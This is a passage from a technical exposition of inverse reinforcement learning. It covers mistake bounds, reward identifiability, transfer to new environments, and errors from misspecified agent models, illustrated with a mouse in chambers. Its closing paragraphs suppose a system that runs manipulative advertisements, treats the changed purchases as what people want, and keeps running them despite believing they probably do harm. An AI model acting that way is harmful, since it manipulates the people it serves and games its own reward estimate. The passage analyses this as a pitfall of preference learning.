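| door between B and C shut | −0.33 and 0.33 | B | A | 0.5 |
| A, or a gamble on C with probability 0.3 and B otherwise | 0.11 and 0.56 | the gamble | A | 0.2 |

Each mistake shrinks the ellipse by 23 per cent. After two mistakes the estimate ranks the chambers correctly, and the learner would make no more mistakes if nature only opened and shut doors. The learner makes its third mistake because the estimate still puts A too low relative to C.

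### What control over the tasks buys

With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the formula allows about 19 million mistakes, while a learner that chooses its own tasks needs eight demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

Much of this gap comes from the ellipsoids, which are easy to compute with but wasteful. The learner could instead keep the exact set of remaining rewards and use its centroid as the estimate, as in one of Zhang and Parkes's methods. Each mistake would then remove at least 37 per cent of the set's volume. The same argument as before would limit the learner to about 13,000 mistakes, although exact centroids are very hard to compute in so many dimensions.

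Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary who chooses the tasks can force any learner to make Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes, where d is the number of states and Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". Each task offers a choice between one state and the reference state, with the task reward set so that, as far as the learner can tell, either is equally likely to be better. The learner guesses wrong about half the time, and seeing the correct choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state. The adversary goes through all d states in this way, then repeats with the halved ranges until they are about as small as ε. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, the proof gives an average of at least 1,250 mistakes.

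The learner that chooses its tasks needs only eight demonstrations because each one contains an informative choice in all 999 states, or about 8,000 choices in total. The adversary's demonstrations contain only one informative choice each. Choosing tasks therefore helps mainly by letting the learner get many informative choices from each demonstration. It also lets the learner get them early, whereas if tasks arise naturally, it may take years for one to expose an error.

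### When the mistakes run out

If a learner can no longer make a mistake in any possible task, it has identified the reward. Amin and colleagues prove this by considering a task reward of −c, which cancels the learner's estimate, so that every policy looks equally good to the learner. If its estimate for some state were wrong by more than ε, the task could involve a choice between that state and the reference state. One would be worse by more than ε, and the learner might pick it.

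In practice, the learner cannot tell when it has reached this point. A long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks have been familiar, and the learner cannot choose different ones.

The bounds so far also assume that demonstrations show exact shares of time. If the person and the learner see only single runs, bad luck can make a good policy look poor. Amin and colleagues therefore let the person object to any action that is more than ε worse than the best one. The person then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, since a run from the start might never reach it. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each demonstration must last 71 steps. The learner averages a batch of demonstrations before making a cut, to avoid removing the true reward by chance. The number of mistakes now grows with d²/ε², apart from logarithms, and the extra factor of 1/ε² is 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

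### Predicting behaviour in a known environment

A learner that knows its next environment can check whether the environments it has already observed are enough for it to act optimally there. Rolland and colleagues provide a test for an entropy-regularised agent, again assuming that the learner knows λ and the agent's policy in each observed environment. They say that two observed environments generalise to a third if every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the first two also leads to optimal behaviour in the third. This holds exactly when every change to the reward that leaves the agent's optimal behaviour unchanged in both observed environments also leaves it unchanged in the third.

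The test uses the same matrices as the one for identification. Let M₁₂ be the matrix for the two observed environments, and M₁₂₃ the matrix for all three. The condition is

rank M₁₂₃ = rank M₁₂ + |S|.

The third environment adds |S| unknowns, the agent's value for each state there. If the rank also rises by |S|, the equations leave as much undetermined as before, so the learner would learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent there.

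Suppose the learner has watched the mouse with both doors open and with the door between B and C shut. The learner cannot tell whether the mouse likes being in A or arriving there. But it can predict what the mouse will do if the floor between B and C becomes slippery, because that affects only whether the mouse ends up in B or C. It cannot predict what the mouse will do if someone shuts the door between A and B.

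A similar result covers changes in the discount factor. If one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, so that the order of the two steps makes no difference, then behaviour at two discount factors determines behaviour at every other. In the ring of four chambers, a step left followed by a step right leads to the same place as the reverse. So although part of the reward can never be identified in the ring, a learner that has watched the mouse at two discount factors can predict its behaviour at any other. Rolland and colleagues found that this also worked on a square grid, where the actions do not quite commute because of the edges.

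In the windy grid and the investing firm, exogenous variables make it impossible to identify the reward. In the grid, four wind patterns were still enough for the learner to generalise to a new one. The recovered reward was visibly different from the true one, but an agent trained with it in an unfamiliar wind pattern learned the optimal policy for the true reward. Four may be enough because any mix of four wind directions is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different mixes.

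The learner observed the firm's behaviour with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. These two environments left 247 dimensions of the reward undetermined, but they passed the test for a third environment with shocks of size 0.6, so the learner could predict how the firm would invest there. This is an impressive extrapolation, but only the size of the shocks changed. If a new technology changed how investment turns into capital, the learner would probably need to know some of the undetermined dimensions to predict the firm's investment.

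### Exact and approximate transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learned reward can give exactly optimal behaviour under every small change in the dynamics, however small the changes, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Wind patterns and productivity shocks avoid this requirement because they vary only a few numbers, whereas the full set of small changes includes others, such as a door between A and B that occasionally sticks.

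The same paper covers agents that must stay within a limit. For example, a delivery driver with a fixed fuel limit behaves like one who has no limit but is penalised for every litre used. A learner that ignores the limit will mistake this penalty for part of the driver's reward, and may mispredict what the driver does when the limit or the road network changes.

Allowing a small loss makes transfer much easier. In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if planning with it loses at most ε under each of them. They prove that a reward learned in a single environment is transferable in this sense to similar environments. If the learner has fitted the agent's behaviour exactly, the loss is at most proportional to

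D² sin² θ,

where D is the largest possible distance between two candidate rewards and θ is here the largest principal angle between the two environments. Because of the square, halving a small angle cuts this bound to about a quarter. This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues' warning about slight changes in the dynamics, which concerned unbounded rewards for individual transitions. Here the rewards depend only on the state and the action, and D is finite.

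With two observed environments, the guarantee extends to all dynamics, but the permitted loss can be very large. It is the error in the fit multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this factor exceeds a trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants are large and point out that they describe the worst case. They also tested transfer on a windy grid, where one agent faced a north wind and another an east wind. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the recovered reward worked better both in a south wind and on a calm grid with the actions switched around.

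*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has demonstrations from one environment and knows the environment in which it will have to act. If the learner estimates the reward first and then plans with it, errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the main effect of those errors, and they prove bounds on the resulting loss. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment confirmed the advantage over the two-step method. Villin and colleagues note that the guarantee requires the original data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment.

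### Acting on all the consistent rewards at once

When the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour imply different optimal policies in a new task, and the learner cannot observe anything more, it needs a rule for choosing a policy.

Suppose the learner has seen the mouse step right everywhere in the open row, and knows that each chamber's reward lies between 0 and 1. The door between B and C then shuts while the mouse is in B. The average of all the rewards consistent with the mouse's behaviour is about (0.36, 0.38, 0.75), so a learner that plans for the average keeps the mouse in B. This could lose up to 0.9 per step, while moving to A could lose up to 1. A learner that wants to limit the worst-case loss should split the mouse's time between A and B, with 47 per cent of the discounted time in A, which keeps the loss to at most 0.47 per step.

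Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take the worst-case approach. They measure how much performance a learner can lose because the reward is ambiguous, and choose the answer that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this approach to judge which of two policies is better, and has guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

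In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case planning can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They prefer the average, but criticise the usual way of computing it. Treating all rewards in a cube as equally likely makes some policies much more likely than others. For the mouse, it gives "step right everywhere" a probability of 32 per cent, although this is only one of eight deterministic policies. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the agent's values and the differences between its actions, choosing the limits so that every policy the agent might show corresponds to the same volume of rewards.

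With this choice, the centroid for a strict optimiser gives 1 to the action the agent took in each state it visited and 0 to the others. For an entropy-regularised agent that can reach every state, the centroid is log π(a | s), which, as we saw, adds nothing to the policy. A learner that averages evenly over all the rewards consistent with the behaviour therefore ends up imitating the agent. When someone shuts the door between B and C, the centroid still gives 1 for every step to the right, so the learner fails just as a copied policy would.

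In states the agent never visited, the centroid offers more than a copied policy because the learner heads for familiar states, where it can repeat the agent's actions. The centroid also needs little data. If a strict optimiser visits ten states, and even the rarest appears in a tenth of all runs, then 53 sufficiently long runs are enough to determine the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. In the original environment, planning with the centroid is optimal for the agent's true reward, provided the learner has the right behavioural model. In a new environment, it minimises the average loss over the chosen set of rewards, but this does not limit the loss under the agent's actual reward.

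Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a grid where, in the new environment, every arrow moved the learner in the opposite direction. The learner mostly repeated the agent's actions in the states where the agent had taken them. They did not measure whether this served any underlying goal. Fu, Luo and Levine had already found that the log-policy reward can fail in new environments, so adversarial IRL assumes that the reward depends only on the state.

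A learner that has seen only one environment can do much worse in new ones than a learner that has seen more. In the test where the information rule of Villin and colleagues had a worst loss of 12.6 in new environments, the worst loss was 24.4 for IRL with the same number of demonstrations from a single environment and 20.0 for copying the agent's policy.

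## What happens when the observed person is not a perfect optimiser?

To recover the true reward, a learner needs a correct model of how the agent turns rewards into choices, even if it can impose any dynamics. If that model is wrong, further experiments can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

### A precise but wrong measurement

On the scale from the worst chamber to the best, the mouse with rewards (1, 0, 2) has B at 0, A at 0.5 and C at 1. Let this mouse be cautious, so that it judges a gamble by the average over the worst half of its possible outcomes. If a gamble leads to C with probability p and to B otherwise, and p is at most 1/2, the worst half consists entirely of B and the gamble is worth nothing to the mouse. For a higher p, the worst half also includes some chance of C, and the gamble is worth

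(p − 1/2)/(1/2) = 2p − 1.

The learner runs the halving search on chamber A, assuming that the mouse maximises its expected reward. The mouse refuses the gamble at p = 1/2, is indifferent at 3/4 and accepts at 7/8. After seven environments, the learner has narrowed the reward of A to a range less than 0.01 wide, next to 0.75. The true value is 0.5, but every choice the learner has seen fits its estimate.

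In general, the search estimates the value of a chamber worth r as (1 + r)/2. This keeps the chambers in the right order but puts all except the worst in the upper half of the scale. The learner can therefore make wrong predictions even when nothing is random. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a corridor of worthless squares puts C five steps from A. Walking to C is then worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 times as much as already being there. The mouse walks, because A is worth only 0.5, but the learner predicts that the mouse will stay because it estimates A's value as 0.75.

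As we saw, a reward measured by gambles can include an ordinary dislike of risk, and a single reward function still explains all the choices in that case. No reward function explains all the choices of the cautious mouse. Suppose it chooses between two gambles. The first leads to C with probability 0.5, the second leads to A with probability 0.6, and both otherwise lead to B. If A were worth 0.75, a maximiser of expected reward would take the first gamble, which would be worth 0.5, over the second, which would be worth 0.45. The cautious mouse takes the second, because the second is worth 0.1 to it and the first is worth 0. Amin and Singh's algorithm never offers this choice, so it never detects the error.

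### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

If the learner cannot assume a particular decision procedure, it could try to infer the procedure together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why this fails without further assumptions. They call the decision procedure a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner maps the reward to exactly that behaviour.

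Any reward at all belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner may ignore its input and always return the observed policy. For the mouse that steps right everywhere, the compatible explanations include these:

- The mouse likes C best and plans well.
- It has no preferences and steps right out of habit.
- It likes each step to the right for its own sake and never looks ahead.
- It likes C least and plans as badly as possible.

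The last explanation comes from a general trick. If we reverse the sign of the true reward and have the planner reverse it back before it does anything else, the behaviour stays the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy an assistant chooses when it knows nothing about the reward, some reward function would make its loss at least half the maximum. The maximum here is the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward.

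When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. With a few more lines, that program can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines can also turn the policy into "no preferences, pure habit" or "likes each observed action for its own sake", so these empty explanations are about as simple as any compatible explanation can be. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because reversing a sign twice takes hardly any code.

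They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would consider right is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes these effects, but the explanation must add the judgement that the digits should have had no influence. People disagree about such judgements. When Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

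The proof does not hold for every programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language, and in some contrived language the right explanation would be the shortest. But we would already have to know the right explanation to choose that language.

### Would more environments help?

Armstrong and Mindermann state in their abstract that observing the agent in enough environments cannot resolve this ambiguity, but later they write only that it "cannot necessarily" do so. Their theorems concern a single environment. To test the stronger statement, we can let the planner be a function F(R, E) of both the reward R and the environment E. A learner who has observed the agent in every environment E then knows its policy B(E) in each one.

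This eliminates one of the explanations above, because a mouse that likes each step to the right for its own sake would keep pushing against a closed door, and the real mouse turns round. But two families of explanations survive. The planner that returns B(E) whatever the reward fits every environment, with any reward. The planner F(−R, E) together with the reversed reward also fits every environment. Simplicity still does not help, because "It has no preferences, but acts exactly as an optimiser with rewards (1, 0, 2) would" takes only slightly longer to write down than "it is an optimiser with rewards (1, 0, 2)". The stronger statement is therefore correct if the planner can be anything.

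All these explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so anyone who only wants predictions can ignore the difference. But it matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, because an assistant that believed the reversed reward was correct would carry the mouse to B and keep it there.

Amin and Singh break the tie by fixing the planner completely, but a weaker assumption can be enough. Suppose the learner knows that γ is 0.9 and assumes only that the mouse correctly compares outcomes that are certain. The learner then varies the length of the worthless corridor between A and C. The cautious mouse walks to C if it is seven steps away but stays in A if it is eight steps away, so the value of A is between 0.9⁷ and 0.9⁶, or 0.48 and 0.53. The learner can now infer from the gamble that the mouse dislikes risk, because a three-quarters chance of C is worth only about half as much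 to it as C itself. However, no behaviour could have confirmed the assumption about certain outcomes, because the reversed pair also fits the walks through the corridor.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative because they define what counts as a reasonable choice. They suggest that people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what others want. In their example, Alice plays poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that beats almost anything he could hold. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could follow the steps of her reasoning and knew what each step referred to. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but that test is an extra environment,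 and it distinguishes the two explanations only because we assume that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows.

### Which errors are harmless?

In practice, a learner's model of the agent is usually roughly right. Skalse and Abate studied how much error such a model can contain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and again in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they also measured the size of the resulting mistakes. Their learner sees a policy and returns some reward that would produce it under the assumed model. They count an error as harmless if every reward the learner might return has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard requires every such reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true one.

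Random mistakes are harmless by the first standard. If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, it finds a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the real agent takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. For example, if a mouse picks the better of two actions 95 per cent of the time, however much better it is, the learner will correctly identify the better action in each chamber. It will also wrongly infer that the better action has the same advantage in every chamber.

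This guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner watched the mouse. To compare chambers across environments, the learner also needs the sizes of the advantages. It can then notice the error, because in a chamber worth 0.5, this mouse accepts a gamble on C equally often at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, whereas a Boltzmann-rational mouse would accept more often at p = 0.9. A learner that runs the halving search using only the mouse's most common choice will correctly place the chamber at 0.5.

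Skalse and Abate prove that getting λ wrong is the only error that is harmless even by the stricter standard, both for Boltzmann-rational and for entropy-regularised agents. If λ is 2 and the learner believes it is 1, it infers rewards half as large as the true ones but still predicts the agent's choices correctly. The mistake matters when the learner adds known rewards to the inferred ones. If two final states are equally accessible and the agent values one by 4 more than the other, the learner will wrongly conclude that a payment of 2 for reaching the less preferred state would make them equally attractive.

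A learner has no such margin if it assumes that the agent is a strict optimiser and that it will see all the agent's optimal actions. Under these assumptions, the learner can infer from the policy which actions are best, and nothing more. If the agent in fact behaves differently from a strict optimiser, then for at least some rewards the learner will mistake it for a strict optimiser with different best actions.

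Mistakes about the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose a mouse can walk straight to its nest or detour through a side chamber, and it walks straight. The mouse's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner believes it is 0.89. One reward function gives 5 for going straight, −890 for entering the side chamber and 1,000 for leaving it for the nest. At 0.89, the detour is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, less than the 5 for going straight, so this reward function fits the mouse's behaviour and the learner may return it. At 0.9, the detour is worth 10. Anyone using this reward function and the correct discount factor to plan for the mouse will send it on the detour, even if it hates the side chamber.

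As we saw, this can happen however small the error is, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are at distance 1. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or makes any error in the dynamics, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

These theorems describe the worst case for a learner that has watched one environment and allows a separate reward for every transition. The example relies on two enormous rewards that almost cancel. If no reward could exceed 10 in size, the error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of this two-step detour by at most 0.1. Experiment design can also help. In Amin and Singh's comparisons, the discount factor cancels, so a learner that is wrong about it still gets the right answer.

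Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, even a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. In the part of the row with only B and C, and with λ = 1, a mouse that gets 0.01 for each step that ends in C steps right 50.25 per cent of the time, while a mouse that loses 0.01 for each such step does so 49.75 per cent of the time. A learner can easily confuse the two mice, although the distance between their rewards is 1. But that distance ignores the scale of the rewards, and the first mouse would lose only 0.01 per step by acting on the wrong one.

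Errors can be much milder when measured by the loss. Villin and colleagues consider an entropy-regularised expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, or whose λ differs a little from the one the learner assumes. A learner that plans with the inferred reward loses at most a constant multiple of what the expert loses, plus the usual estimation error. More demonstrations reduce the estimation error but not the part of the bound that comes from the expert's loss. If only λ is wrong, that part grows with the square of the relative error, so halving the error cuts it to roughly a quarter. The guarantee requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment on the menu. The cautious mouse does not meet this condition, because no single reward explains its choices.

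Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found in experiments that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Learning the model from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model and the reward in two separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

### Telling attitudes to risk apart

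If the learner has a list of possible planners, it can design environments to find the right one. Cheng and colleagues do this for attitudes to risk. Each candidate on their finite list consists of a cost for every state, a rule for weighing good and bad outcomes and, when there is a sequence of decisions, a discount factor. The choice between the two gambles on A and C can separate two such candidates. One maximises expected reward and values A at 0.75. The other judges a gamble by the worst half of its outcomes and values A at 0.5. The halving search cannot tell them apart, but when offered the two gambles, the first candidate picks the one on C and the second picks the one on A.

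As we saw, their theorems guarantee such an environment for every pair of different candidates. In it, no action (or, for a sequence of decisions, no complete policy) is optimal for both, so even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily reveals which of the two it is not. When two candidates differ only in patience, the environment can offer a moderately good state at once or a better one later. The theorems rest on several conditions:

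- There are at least three states and two actions, and no two states have the same cost.
- The lowest cost is 0 and the highest is 1, which only fixes the units.
- The agent gives worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones, and the weight on the very worst is bounded.
- In a sequence of decisions, the agent applies its attitude to risk one step at a time.

The learner needs three distinct costs to identify an agent's attitude to risk. If every state costs either 0 or 1, actions differ only in their chance of the bad outcome. Cautious and bold agents both choose the action with the smallest chance, so the learner cannot infer their attitude to risk from their choices. With a middle cost, the learner can offer a choice between a likely small loss and an unlikely large one.

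The condition on weights excludes some familiar behaviour. For example, someone who buys lottery tickets gives extra weight to a very good outcome, and no candidate on the list allows this.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, if the list of candidates is complete, even randomly chosen environments identify the true one in the long run. In simulations with 36 candidates, random choice took up to 5,000 rounds. Choosing environments in which the most likely candidates would lead to clearly different choices was much faster. The learner can also speed things up by reacting more strongly to each answer, but reacting too strongly may make it settle on the wrong candidate.

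In another test, the true attitude was missing from the list. The simulated agent judged each option by the average over the worst 76 per cent of outcomes, and the list contained 21 evenly spaced percentages from 10 to 90, so the nearest candidates were 74 and 78. The learner was uncertain at first, then settled on one of these. This was a good approximation, but the learner became just as confident as if the candidate were exactly right. If the agent had a kind of attitude that the list did not cover, the nearest candidate could be far off.

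The list also acts as a normative assumption, because every candidate on it tries to keep its costs low, as it weighs them. If the list also included a candidate's opposite, with reversed costs that it tries to keep high, no environment could distinguish the two.

### Mistaken beliefs, learning and strategy

Rawat and Rust write that both the economists' method and IRL rely on the assumption that people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. When an experimenter changes the dynamics, those beliefs may be wrong.

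A mistaken belief can lead to the same choices as an attitude to risk. Suppose a pessimistic mouse maximises expected reward, but believes that a gamble with a true chance p of success succeeds with probability 2p − 1, or never if p is at most 1/2. It makes the same choices as the cautious mouse in every gamble described so far. More generally, averaging over the worst half of the outcomes is the same as taking an expectation after doubling the chances of that half and ignoring the rest, so no set of gambles can distinguish caution from this kind of pessimism.

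The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because accurate information would change the pessimist's choices but not the cautious mouse's. To tell the two apart, the learner can keep the odds the same, let the mouse watch the gate operate many times, and see whether its choices change.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs and rewards together as parts of its world model, which includes the reward and how the other variables in the environment depend on one another. Behaviour only partly determines this model, but the paper shows that an observer can still give guarantees about the agent's behaviour under some changes to the environment.

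Waiting for the agent to learn the new dynamics does not always solve the problem. Suppose a chamber is worth 0.45, and a new gate leads from it to C three times out of four and to B otherwise. The mouse starts by thinking the odds are even, as if it had already seen one success and one failure, so it tries the gate. One time in four, this first attempt leads to B. When the experimenter puts the mouse back, its count is one success and two failures, so it now estimates the chance of success at 1/3. If it considers only the next gamble, it will never try the gate again or learn the true odds. A learner who waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle will then wrongly conclude that the chamber is worth at least 0.75.

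An agent may also try an option just to see what happens, and a learner that assumes optimal choice will mistake this for a preference. But a learner that allows for exploration can benefit from it, because the agent enters situations that an optimal agent would avoid. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which observing agents as they explored made the reward easier to identify when demonstrations were scarce.

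A person who knows that someone is measuring their preferences has a further reason to choose differently. Suppose a company plans to close a place that a resident values at 0.5, and will pay compensation based on the value it infers. To be paid more, the resident can answer all seven questions in the halving search as someone with a value of 0.9 would. The answers will be consistent, and the company will infer 0.9.

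If the gambles are real and each lasts a month, the resident has to keep up the pretence by refusing gambles at odds of 0.75, 0.875, 0.89 and 0.90 that they would rather accept. In total, they lose about the value of 1.4 months in the best place. If the questions are hypothetical, the resident loses nothing by lying. In both cases, the company has misdescribed the environment, because it thinks the resident is choosing only between staying and a gamble, when the resident is also choosing how much compensation to receive. The inference therefore fails for the same reason as with any other error in the dynamics.

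The learner may also change the agent, as Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then sees them buy the product may infer that they really like it. People may now have a different reward and pursue it well, or they may have the same reward as before and the advertisements have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit everything the system observes, so choosing between them again requires an assumption from outside the data.

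A system that acts on its estimate may even get a higher expected reward because of the confusion. Suppose it assigns a 1 per cent probability to the explanation that advertisements change what people want. Without advertisements, a person gets a reward of 5 under either explanation. With them, the person gets 10 if their wants have changed and 4.97 if they have not, because the purchases score slightly lower on the original reward. The expected reward with advertisements is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.97 = 5.02, which is more than 5, so a system that maximises expected reward will run them even though it assigns a 99 per cent probability to their doing harm.
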